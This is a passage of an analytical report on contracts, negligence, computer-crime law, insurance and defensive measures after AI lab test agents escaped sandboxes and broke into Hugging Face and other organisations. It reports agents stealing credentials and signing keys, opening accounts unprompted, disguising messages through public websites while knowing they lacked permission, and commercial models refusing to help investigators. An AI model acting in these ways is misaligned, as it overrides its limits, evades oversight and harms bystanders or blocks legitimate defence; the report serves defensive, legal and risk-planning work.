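Neither lab applies the cap to the indemnity that customers give it, so customers should read that indemnity carefully. If data leaks from OpenAI and the people it describes sue OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the customer to pay because the claim is arguably "related to" the customer's content. An arbitrator might well reject that argument, but the customer can prevent the dispute by excluding claims caused by the lab's own breach from the indemnity. Anthropic's terms already include such an exception.

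### Whether harm from research falls inside the terms

If test agents got from a lab's research network into its stores of customer data, the ordinary terms would apply, because both labs define a breach by what happens to the data, whatever the cause. The customer would get a notice if the leak included personal data. The customer could also claim up to the liability cap by showing that the lab had broken a security or confidentiality duty.

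The terms cover a break-in by the agents to the customer's own systems much less well. OpenAI defines its services as what it offers for purchase or use in the customer's account, which leaves out an unreleased research model. It defines a "Security Emergency" only as something that the customer or its users cause. The notice duties wouldn't apply, because they cover only data that the lab or its suppliers hold.

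A customer's lawyer would probably start with OpenAI's list of promised security measures, which include separating testing from production and blocking network traffic it hasn't permitted. On a generous reading, the July escape broke the second promise. But most of the list is about protecting the service and customer data, and OpenAI could reply that it never promised to protect customers' networks from its own.

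If a lab's test agent attacks a customer's servers, the customer could argue that the attack had nothing to do with its subscription, so the contract's liability cap doesn't apply. It could then sue for the whole loss, as a non-customer would. Anthropic's cap covers claims "arising out of or related to" its terms, and OpenAI's covers liability under its agreement.

Adding a clause about research incidents without changing the liability cap may reduce a firm's $15 million claim to a year's fees. The clause should therefore state that it adds to the firm's other legal rights and that the ordinary cap does not apply to it.

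### What the cap leaves uncovered

The invented hosting firm pays its lab $2.4 million a year and estimates that a leak of data held by the lab (scenario C) would cost $20 million.

| Liability cap | The lab pays at most | The firm bears at least |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fees | $2.4 million | $17.6 million |
| Higher cap for security harm | $12 million | $8 million |

With $12 million in reserves, the firm could survive an $8 million loss but not one of $17.6 million. It estimates a 2% chance of a leak each year, so the higher cap would save it an expected $192,000 a year (2% of the extra $9.6 million). That saving alone would justify paying up to 8% more for the lab's services, and the firm could probably justify paying somewhat more because the higher cap could also keep it solvent.

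These figures hold only if the firm can recover every dollar up to the cap. If $14 million of the loss were lost business, which Anthropic's terms exclude, the firm could claim only $6 million, even with a $12 million cap. It needs to negotiate which losses are excluded as well as the cap, for example by having the contract count the cost of investigating the leak, notifying users and restoring data as direct losses.

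Both labs base the cap on fees already paid, so it is lowest at the start of a contract. If the firm paid monthly and the leak came after three months, the cap would be $600,000. A buyer that spends $500 a month would have a cap of $6,000 after a year, and a company on a free trial would have a cap of zero. OpenAI also accepts no liability for features it labels beta or preview. Engineers who let a free coding agent change production code may therefore have no useful claim under the contract. A cap with a fixed dollar minimum avoids most of this problem.

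### Clauses to negotiate

Negotiated clauses belong in the order form that both sides sign. OpenAI's order form overrides its standard agreement where the two conflict, and OpenAI rejects any terms in a customer's purchase order. Eight clauses would extend a contract to cover the lab's research.

| Clause | What it does | Likely objection | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of research incidents | The lab warns the firm within 48 hours of suspecting that a model under test reached its systems, accounts or data | Early facts are often wrong, and a notice may look like an admission | A short notice within 72 hours that admits no fault, with details to follow |
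| No testing against the firm's systems | The lab needs written consent before it lets a model under test act on them | A lab can't check every site that a model visits | The lab blocks a list of addresses that the firm supplies |
| Responsibility for agents | The lab answers for what its models do, whatever anyone intended | Customers also direct agents, and the lab can't control them | Cover only models that the lab or its contractors are running |
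| Higher cap for security harm | The lab pays up to $12 million | The price assumes the standard cap | $5 million or three years' fees, whichever is greater |
| Duties for evaluators | Outside testers accept the same duties | The lab can't dictate terms to a government tester | Cover the testers that the lab pays |
| Preserved logs | The lab keeps records of test runs and shares the relevant ones after an incident | Logs are bulky and contain secrets | Keep cyber evaluation logs for a year and let a neutral expert search them |
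| Audit or summary reports | The firm or its auditor checks the lab's research controls | Thousands of customers can't all inspect a research network | A yearly summary from an outside assessor |
| Suspension and exit | After a serious research incident, the firm can cut off the lab's agents and leave without penalty | Customers would use any bad headline to escape a commitment | Exit only if the lab fails to explain its fixes within 30 days |

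The notice clause needs a broad definition of an incident, and OpenAI already uses something close to one with its own suppliers. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) require subcontractors to report any actual or reasonably suspected unauthorised access to OpenAI's systems, or to its customers' systems, within 24 hours. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) give other suppliers 48 hours to report incidents that affect OpenAI's data. A lab that sets these deadlines for its suppliers would find it hard to argue that a 48-hour deadline is impractical for itself.

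The deadline starts only when the lab suspects an incident, so the firm should also ask the lab to review the records of every cyber evaluation within a set time, such as 30 days.

The ban on testing would have covered the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because Anthropic had deliberately set a model to work on real websites. It would have done less about the break-ins, since no lab chose those victims as targets. The responsibility clause covers them. Without that clause, a lab could argue that no employee decided to attack anyone. That argument would also make it hard to use OpenAI's exception for wilful misconduct. The fallback excludes agents that the customer directs, which seems fair because the customer chooses what those agents can access.

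The clause on evaluators fills a gap in the labs' existing contracts. Both labs promise to pass their data protection duties on to subprocessors, but subprocessors are companies that handle customers' personal data, and a tester like Irregular may handle none. OpenAI's general supplier rules define a security incident as harm to OpenAI's data, so the definition might not cover an incident in which a model left a supplier's sandbox and entered someone else's website.

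OpenAI also forbids its professional services subcontractors from telling outsiders about an incident involving OpenAI's systems unless OpenAI directs them to or the law requires it. A tester bound by a similar rule might have to wait for the lab's permission before warning a victim. The firm should ask the lab to let testers warn victims directly.

Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, so a lab that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence before it started looking. OpenAI requires its professional services subcontractors to keep security logs for at least a year, which also seems a reasonable minimum for logs of a lab's own tests.

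Both labs already let customers audit how they handle personal data, generally once a year and at the customer's expense, but neither extends these audits to research. Most firms would learn more from a good summary by an outside assessor than from inspecting a lab themselves, because few have staff who could evaluate a sandbox.

Exit terms differ more between the labs. Anthropic's standard terms let a customer leave at any time. An OpenAI customer that has committed to a minimum spend owes the rest immediately if the agreement ends, unless the customer ended it because OpenAI failed to fix a material breach within 30 days. A break-in at another company may not be a breach of the customer's agreement.

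A firm should also plan for the possibility that the lab will suspend the service. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension, even one that the law requires, like the one in June. The firm is unlikely to get that term changed, but it could ask for a refund of prepaid fees and time to export its data.

### What the US government obtained

Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, so there is little evidence of which clauses labs will accept, but the versions for US government buyers are public. In its April 2026 version, OpenAI promises to report a personal data breach within 72 hours, whereas its public terms set no fixed deadline. OpenAI also drops the customer's indemnity and agrees to make no material change to the agreement unless both sides sign. The government version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* adds a warranty that the overall security of Anthropic's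 services will not materially decrease. Both labs kept the 12-month cap.

OpenAI explains in an addendum that some of its ordinary terms conflict with procurement law, so a private buyer should not expect to get everything the government did. Even the US government accepted the standard cap, so a mid-sized company will probably have to pay for a higher one. A company with little bargaining power should prioritize asking for notice of incidents, because giving notice places almost no burden on the lab and the other clauses are hard to use if the company never learns of the incident.

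### When the lab is the customer

The example firm also stores the lab's datasets, which makes the lab its customer. The firm's own terms of service govern if the lab signed up online, but the firm may have agreed to the lab's terms if the lab's purchasing department sent a contract. OpenAI's supplier measures require a supplier to hand over audit logs on request and to let OpenAI review the supplier's records until a year after the agreement ends. They contain no matching duties for OpenAI. A firm could ask for the incident, log and review terms to apply both ways, which would take little drafting.

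Online services commonly make customers responsible for activity under their accounts, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their own terms. Such a term would not have covered most of what the agents did in July, because they got into Hugging Face through software flaws and other users' credentials. The host's terms should make the customer responsible for any model that the customer or its contractors run, whichever account the model uses.

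The terms also need a clause on automated access. It could require agents to use only credentials that the host issued to that customer, and to identify who runs them and whom to call in an emergency. It could also bar agents from opening accounts without a named person's approval. These rules would not have stopped the July agents, which knew they lacked permission, but they would make it easier to show that the customer broke the contract.

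It is less clear whom the terms bind when an agent opens an account by itself, as GPT-5.6 Sol did during AISI's July test. In most US states, an automated program can form a contract for whoever uses it, even if no person reviews the deal. It is uncertain whether this rule covers an account that nobody asked the agent to open.

A host should also check whether the liability cap in its own terms protects the lab. Suppose the lab pays the host $60,000 a year for storage, and the terms limit each side's liability to a year's fees. If a break-in by the lab's agents caused $15 million in losses and the cap applied, the lab would owe at most $60,000. The host can prevent this by excluding unauthorised access from the cap. If the lab objects, the host can point out that OpenAI requires its own customers to cover, without a cap, third-party claims over their misuse of its service.

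### What DORA requires in financial firms' contracts

Financial firms in the European Union have more bargaining power because the law requires certain terms in their technology contracts. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial businesses since January 2025. It covers digital services they buy on an ongoing basis, which would normally include access to a lab's models.

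Every such contract must describe the service, state whether the supplier may subcontract important parts of it, and name the places where the supplier will process data. It must let the firm recover its data if the supplier fails or the contract ends. The supplier must also cooperate with regulators and help with any incident related to the service, free or at a price agreed in advance.

DORA requires more of the contract when the service supports a critical or important function, such as processing payments. The contract must then set measurable performance targets and require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect the service. The supplier must test its contingency plans and take part in the firm's advanced security tests. The firm and its regulators can inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm gets a transition period when it leaves the supplier.

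Under these rules, a bank cannot lawfully use a lab's models for a critical function if the lab refuses audit rights, so the lab has to agree or lose the sale. Other European banks would have to turn down the models for the same reason. Once the lab is negotiating these terms, the bank can also ask that the lab be required to report research incidents.

The bank would have to ask, because DORA's incident and audit rules mostly concern the service it buys and probably don't cover a break-in by test agents at another company. The rules on ending a contract are wider, because a financial firm must be able to leave if there is evidence of weaknesses in the supplier's overall management of technology risk. A bank could reasonably argue that the July break-in was such evidence. DORA does not set a minimum liability cap, so a bank has to bargain over compensation like any other customer.

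Companies outside finance can't use the legal argument, but they can ask a lab for the terms it gives European banks. A hosting firm with bank customers has a better case, because it is itself a technology supplier under DORA. If it uses a lab's models in a service that supports a bank's critical functions, the bank will expect it to pass some of the same duties on to the lab.

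## Who pays when no contract covers the loss

In July, OpenAI's agents took over a container belonging to a Modal customer. The customer had no contract with OpenAI, so it had no contractual right to compensation. A third party in this position can sue for negligence, sue under a computer-crime statute, or claim on its own insurance. Insurance is the most dependable of the three, because negligence law often excludes purely financial losses and computer-crime statutes mostly require an intent that nobody at OpenAI seems to have had.

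### Negligence on the July facts

A bystander that sues a lab for negligence has to prove that the lab owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. It does not have to prove intent. Under strict liability it would not have to prove carelessness either, but law professor Ryan Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

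California law matters most because OpenAI is based there. By default, people and companies in California owe ordinary care to anyone their conduct might injure, which plausibly includes the owners of computers that a lab's agents could attack. OpenAI's best reply is that this duty would make it liable to almost everyone on the internet for losses of any size. Courts limit duties for that reason, especially when the loss is only financial.

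The bystander has strong evidence of breach. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert, and they restarted cyber tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server meant to help contain them. OpenAI could answer that it had validated the sandbox, rebuilt the server and reported the flaw, and that the agents then got out in a way nobody had anticipated. It could add that such tests have no settled standard of care, but the restart still seems very hard to defend.

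OpenAI has also said that every major lab has this problem, but that is a weak defence to negligence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Such radios were not yet standard, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

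The bystander generally couldn't use OpenAI's later fixes, such as its 30-minute rule for severe alerts, to prove that the earlier practice was careless. US courts exclude that evidence so that defendants aren't afraid of making fixes. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. That argument would work better against Irregular, which left an internet connection open, than against OpenAI, because even a careful lab can miss an unknown flaw.

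Causation is fairly simple at first, because the July break-in would not have happened if OpenAI had stopped the tests for good on June 27. But OpenAI could point out that the Modal customer had left open an address where anyone could run code. In California, a victim's own carelessness reduces its award but does not necessarily defeat the claim, so a victim that was 30% to blame for a $1 million loss would recover $700,000.

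OpenAI could also argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. Courts judge this by what a defendant knew or should have known at the time. Agents had misused Hugging Face users' accounts in May, so an attack on Hugging Face was easier to foresee than one on Modal's customer. But a plaintiff usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and OpenAI knew by July 5 that its agents attacked systems outside their task.

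The July disclosures affect the next case, though they can't make OpenAI's earlier decisions look worse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), expects the next organisation in OpenAI's position to find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences. That seems right for any lab or testing contractor that has run a cyber evaluation since late July.

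### Losses that are only financial

The bystander's biggest problem is likely to be that its loss is purely financial. When natural gas leaked from a storage site near Los Angeles for months in 2015 and 2016, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that those businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The harm was foreseeable, but the court worried that allowing such claims would leave no sensible limit on liability.

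English courts make a similar distinction. In *Spartan Steel* (1973), a contractor cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on it, but not the profit on batches it could not process during the power cut.

OpenAI's agents copied data and ran code on other people's machines, but nobody has reported physical damage. A victim could argue that altered servers are damaged property and that cleaning them is repair. Courts disagree on whether harm to data or software counts as property damage, so the victim might recover its clean-up costs. Its claim for business lost because customers stopped trusting it would be much weaker.

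California allows some claims for financial loss when the two sides have a "special relationship". In 1979 its Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a contractor whose renovation delays had cost it business, even though the contractor's agreement was with the landlord. The work was meant to benefit the restaurant, so the harm was easy to anticipate and confined to one known victim. A host that stores a lab's datasets might try a similar argument, but a bystander the lab had never heard of could hardly make it.

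From December 9, 2026, Europe's new product liability rules will make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective software, including AI. Only individuals can claim, so the rules won't help companies whose losses no contract covers.

### The intent problem in computer-crime law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, deals better with financial loss. Victims can sue under it for the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring their systems. They normally need at least $5,000 in losses within a year, which a short outside investigation would exceed. But the main offences require someone to have accessed a computer knowingly or intentionally, and the act rules out civil claims for negligent software design, so a bystander can't win under it simply by showing negligence.

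The best-known case on intent involves the Morris worm. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers. He wanted to demonstrate security flaws and did not mean to cause damage. He had tried to limit the copying but misjudged how fast the program would spread. It crashed or stalled computers at universities and military sites across the country.

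The law at the time covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he also intended the loss. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that they had to prove only that he intended the access, and it upheld his conviction.

Congress has since rewritten that part of the act. One current offence covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Ballard Spahr lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish argue that a lab could be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the internet. They cite Morris, whose program also spread without further direction, and *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court allowed a claim that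 a carmaker's remote software update had unintentionally damaged a vehicle's system.

Neither precedent settles how the law treats access that a developer may not have intended. Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update, so both intended the access. OpenAI told its agents to attack test programs, but no evidence has emerged that any employee wanted them to enter Hugging Face. If nobody intended the access, recklessness about damage is not enough for liability.

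Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) is more cautious for this reason. The law firm sees little difficulty if a user tells an agent to hack someone, because the agent is then just a tool. If the user gives vague instructions, a court may ask how predictable the break-in was. If the agent does something nobody anticipated, intent is hard to prove unless the operator ignored warnings or disabled safety controls.

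OpenAI had done both to some degree. Alston & Bird published its analysis on July 30, about four weeks before OpenAI's technical report revealed how many warnings there had been, so the firm might now think a claim is more likely to succeed.

A plaintiff could also allege wilful blindness, which courts can treat as knowledge. Under the test the US Supreme Court described in 2011, the defendant must have believed that a fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI's responders investigated the June alert but badly misjudged what to do next, which looks more like carelessness than deliberate avoidance. Some of the agents' written reasoning clearly indicated that they lacked permission, but a court probably wouldn't treat that reasoning as the company's knowledge. A company can be responsible for what its employees know, but an AI agent isn't an employee.

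Intent would be easier to prove if the victim had already objected. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shopped in customers' Amazon accounts with their permission, after expressly telling the company to stop. According to Alston & Bird, the court found that Amazon was likely to win on some of its claims and ordered Perplexity to stop, but as of July the order was on hold during an appeal. The case is not a precedent for an accidental break-in, because Perplexity intended its agent to use Amazon. But it suggests that a victim that identifies a lab's agents should immediately tell the lab in writing that they have no authorisation. If the lab then let them continue, it would struggle to argue that the access was unintended.

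In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against people who use AI to break into computers. The order created no new offence, so prosecutors would face the same difficulty in proving intent.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. Its basic offence requires a person to intend to gain unauthorised access, and Mishcon de Reya thinks nobody had that intent in July. A more serious offence covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but only if they know that what they are doing is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause cyber harm should be an offence. Even if Parliament made it one, victims would probably still need another legal basis to claim their losses, because the existing act gives them no right to sue.

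### What California's AB 316 changes

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore could not defeat a negligence claim in California just by showing that the agents chose Hugging Face themselves.

Under AB 316, a lab can still raise other defences, such as that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that the victim was partly to blame. The plaintiff must also prove every part of the case. California's hacking statute, for example, covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else's access. A lab that runs an agent arguably causes whatever access the agent gains, but the plaintiff must show that the lab did so knowingly.

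The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is testing this argument. It sued OpenAI under both laws on September 29, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. According to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

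LASST was not a victim of the break-in, but it has to show an injury of its own to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. It cites the dozens of hours it says its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the incident. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was doing nothing. Hugging Face has reasons not to sue. OpenAI is its customer, the two companies worked together on the investigation, and Hugging Face agreed in September to sell itself to Nvidia.

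### California's suit and the other legal action

The most important case so far is the one California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought against OpenAI on November 16. He had announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two legal theories. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and by misleading the public about its precautions. The state says OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure sandboxes, then broke its own internal policies. The second theory is that the tests are a public nuisance, a doctrine governments more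 often use against hazards such as pollution. This theory fits the facts fairly well because the state can base it on the danger to everyone with a computer online, without proving each victim's loss.

The state also alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The number is alarming, but outsiders can't tell how many of these incidents involved a break-in at another organisation and how many stayed inside OpenAI, because, according to the state, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The figure therefore doesn't show that there were 80 more cases like Hugging Face. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible examples of problematic behaviour by agents, but those reports presumably use a much looser definition.

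*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to stop the unfair practices, restore money that people and organisations lost to them, and fine each responsible defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation and held both named OpenAI entities responsible, the fines would total $400,000. They could be much higher if it counted each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation. The fines would go to public funds in either case. Victims may not get much from the request to restore money either, because courts applying this law generally order defendants to return what they took from people, not to pay damages for other losses.

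According to Smalley, OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that every major lab has found. It also cited its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. The comparison with other labs is accurate in that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own monitoring.

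Fifteen state attorneys general had already written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 3, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They told OpenAI to keep all records about the break-in, earlier incidents, its testing policies and any staff concerns about safeguards. They warned that a court could penalise OpenAI for losing evidence, and asked it to stop tests that prompt models to pursue advanced exploitation until it can run them safely. The letter is a demand, not a court order, but it may help private victims because records kept for the states would still exist if a bystander sued. A bystander should still send its own letter, because the states' demand might not cover its case.

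Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several other organisations that labs' agents reached or tried to reach, including a university's digital library and an Australian government health database.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Target | What they asked for | Compensation for victims? |
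|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 3 | Fifteen attorneys general | OpenAI | Preserved records and a halt to some cyber tests | No |
| September 29 | LASST | OpenAI | A court order against unauthorised access | No |
| Week of November 9 | Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups | Five labs | A court order | No |
| November 16 | California | OpenAI | Court orders, restored money and fines | Possibly a little |

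Bystanders are unlikely to be compensated through these cases for damage to their systems. But the cases could change how labs run their tests, and they could bring out evidence that helps victims who sue later.

### What insurance would pay

A company will usually collect on its own cyber insurance long before it recovers anything through a lawsuit. Most policies cover the cost of investigating a break-in, restoring data and notifying people, as well as income lost while systems are down. They also cover claims that customers bring against the company. The company pays an initial amount, called the retention, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit.

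The wording of an insurance policy determines whether an unintended break-in by a lab's AI agent counts as an attack. Many policies cover any unauthorised access to the company's systems, so the intruder's motive doesn't matter. Others refer to a "malicious" act or an intent to cause harm. An insurer could then argue that OpenAI meant no harm and that software can't be malicious. The insured company would answer that stealing credentials and running hostile code is malicious by any ordinary standard. The company's argument seems stronger, but it should try to avoid having this dispute during an incident. Before renewal, it should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers break-ins by AI agents, whoever runs them and whatever they intended. Some insurers have already added wording that covers security failures caused by AI.

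Insurance exclusions for state-backed cyberattacks could also delay a payout. Hugging Face did not know for several days who had attacked it, and an insurer that suspected a government might reasonably have waited before paying.

General liability insurance would help much less. It covers injury and damage to physical property, which under standard US forms doesn't include electronic data. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for harm involving generative AI. These mostly concern the policyholder's own use of AI, but the insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies that applies to AI used by anyone. Under wording like that, a host could lose its cover for customers' claims because the intruder was an AI agent, even if the host used no AI.

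A lab's insurance can also matter to a victim, particularly if the defendant is a small testing contractor that couldn't pay a large judgment itself. California doesn't let insurers cover wilful acts, so a victim that proved a contractor had intended the break-in might win its case but lose access to the contractor's insurance. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint, Anthropic warned investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A break-in at one host would cause a far smaller loss, and ordinary policies can cover much of it.

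### The hosting firm's $15 million break-in

In scenario A, test agents break into the invented hosting firm and cause an average loss of $15 million. Suppose the firm has a cyber policy with a $10 million limit and a $500,000 retention, and its contract with the lab doesn't cover the break-in. The loss could be divided as follows.

| Part of the loss | Amount | Would the policy cover it? | Could a negligence claim recover it? | Could a CFAA claim recover it, if the firm proved intent? |
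|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation and rebuilding | $4 million | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |
| Customers' claims against the firm | $3 million | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Income lost while systems are down | $2 million | Yes | Unlikely | Yes |
| Customers who leave afterwards | $6 million | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The policy covers $9 million of this, so the insurer pays $8.5 million after the retention and the firm bears $6.5 million. The firm has $12 million in reserves, so it survives a loss that would have bankrupted it without the insurance. Most of the firm's share is business it loses afterwards, which neither the policy nor either kind of lawsuit is likely to cover. Its best chance of recovering that money is a contract term that makes the lab responsible for its agents. Unlike a bystander, the firm can ask for such a term because the lab is its customer.

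A lawsuit might not be worth its cost even without insurance. Suppose the firm could claim the $7 million in the first two rows, had a 25% chance of winning, and would lose 20% of the award because of its own weak security. The claim would be worth $1.4 million on average, less than the roughly $2 million the case might cost in legal fees, so the firm would probably do better to settle.

If the insurer pays, it can usually take over the firm's claim against the lab for the amount it paid. An insurer with several similar claims has more reason to sue than a single victim, and it has no business relationship with the lab to protect. The first lawsuit to seek payment from a lab for a break-in may therefore come from an insurer. The insurer's rights would be no better than the firm's, so the firm should check that its own terms of service don't waive or cap such claims.

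The policy limit also needs to fit the worst losses the firm thinks plausible. The firm's highest estimate for a break-in is $40 million. A $10 million policy would leave the firm to pay at least $30 million, two and a half times its reserves.

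## Limiting a lab's access and responding to an incident

The hosting firm can do more to prevent or limit a break-in than to recover the money afterwards. The most useful measures work whichever lab is running the test, and against human attackers too.

### Limits that work whatever the lab does

The easiest measure is to cancel exposed credentials before an agent finds them. OpenAI reports that its agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a dataset on Hugging Face itself. A host should therefore search the files its users publish, as well as code-sharing sites and archives of leaked text. It should also make sure that any credentials it finds are cancelled. GitGuardian (2026) reports that 64% of the leaked credentials that were valid in 2022 still had not been revoked in 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for this problem and gains from a high figure, but even half that rate would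 be bad. It also found that for about 46% of critical credentials, issuers offer no way to check whether they still work, so cancelling a doubtful one is usually quicker than investigating it.

Some credentials will leak, so each one should give access to very little and expire soon. On July 11, one stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several Hugging Face clusters because of a set-up mistake, according to noze. The next day, a key meant for automated software work let them reach 181 devices on the company's private network. A company can start by listing every account with administrator rights on more than one system and asking why it has them.

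Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives vetted security teams freer use of Claude, requires them to replace their keys at least every seven days and will bar long-lived keys from December 15. A company could reasonably hold a lab's agents to the same standard. But short lifetimes don't help if an intruder takes a signing key, which a system uses to issue new credentials. The July agents took signing keys from both Hugging Face and OpenAI and could then make valid credentials for themselves. Ordinary programs should not be able to read these keys.

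Hugging Face was most exposed on the machines that processed files uploaded by strangers. The break-in started there, and those machines also held credentials for other production systems. Such machines should hold no long-lived credentials, have no route to internal systems, and contact only a short list of outside addresses. Blocking only disreputable addresses would not have been enough, because the agents passed instructions and results through well-known public websites. The example firm estimated that fully rebuilding its upload systems would cost $200,000 a year, but removing the credentials from them would probably cost much less and prevent much of the damage.

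A lab's coding agent needs similar limits. It can work on one repository at a time, without production credentials, and propose changes that only a person can approve. On July 13, a change the agents proposed at Hugging Face set off an automated run before anyone had approved the change. Automated checks on unapproved code should therefore run without credentials too. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to test that they can quickly shut down a misbehaving agent. The test should include cancelling the agent's credentials, because anyone who has copied them can still use them after the agent stops.

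A company can also plant decoy credentials, which give no access and raise an alarm when someone tries them. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research environment. None of the 2026 reports describes a decoy catching an agent, but the July agents collected credentials wherever they found them and tested many, so they would probably have tried a decoy. Each important system should have a different decoy, so that the alarm shows which system the intruder has reached.

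### Keeping the work going without the lab

A company will hesitate to cut off a lab if doing so would stop its own work. In June, Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with almost no notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both late on a Friday, while older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept working. The easiest fallback was therefore an older Anthropic model, which would not help a customer that needed to cut off Anthropic itself. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity industry, so a company should also ask its security vendors what they would do if they lost access to their model.

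A second American lab could receive the same kind of government order. The June directive barred access for foreign nationals, even those in the United States. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advises customers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. An open-weight model on the company's own machines is harder to withdraw, though the best ones are some months behind the leading labs' models.

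The company has to adapt its prompts and tools to the standby model, check the results on past work, and practise switching. Suppose the example firm's $80,000 a year for a standby covers $15,000 in minimum fees, $50,000 in engineers' time and $15,000 for quarterly drills. A standby that works saves an expected $150,000 a year, or $70,000 after costs. If the firm skips the drills and the switch then works only half the time, the expected saving falls to $75,000 and the cost to $65,000, for a net saving of $10,000. The standby supplier should not hold live credentials until it is needed, because they would be another route to harm.

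Managers who depend on a lab have an incentive to play down its incidents, so the company should decide in advance what will trigger a review or an exit.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The lab says its model may have entered the company's systems | Suspend its agents and cancel their credentials that day; decide about the contract later |
| The lab discloses a break-in elsewhere | Search the company's logs within two days and review the lab's access within two weeks |
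| The lab doesn't explain the cause and the fix within 30 days | Remove its access to production systems |
| The same cause leads to a second break-in | Move any work that needs deep access to another supplier |
| The lab or a government stops the service | Switch to the standby, then decide whether to return |
| The lab's answers turn out to contradict its own records | Leave |

When a company stops working with a lab, it should first cancel credentials and close network links, then export its data and get written confirmation that the lab has deleted its copy. If a lawsuit is possible, the company should ask the lab to preserve the relevant records before asking it to delete anything.

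### How Hugging Face found and investigated the break-in

Hugging Face's AI triage system raised the alarm in July by connecting signals that each looked minor. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying it had to "correlate thousands of low-signal events across several systems". Most of the agents' actions failed, and the failures hid the few that worked.

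The system worked, but late. According to noze, several security tools had produced alerts during the attack, but nothing raised their priority as it should have. A company without an AI triage system can get part of the benefit from a simple rule, such as paging someone when three different systems produce minor alerts about the same account within an hour.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the commercial models that refused to help were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone launching one. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help decode the agents' disguised messages, rebuild the timeline and list the stolen credentials.

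Searching the logs without decoding them found only about a quarter of the secrets that the team eventually recovered. A company that replaced only the credentials found this way could have left most of the stolen ones working. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew about and began replacing others as a precaution, which seems right, because cancelling a credential is much faster than proving that nobody took it.

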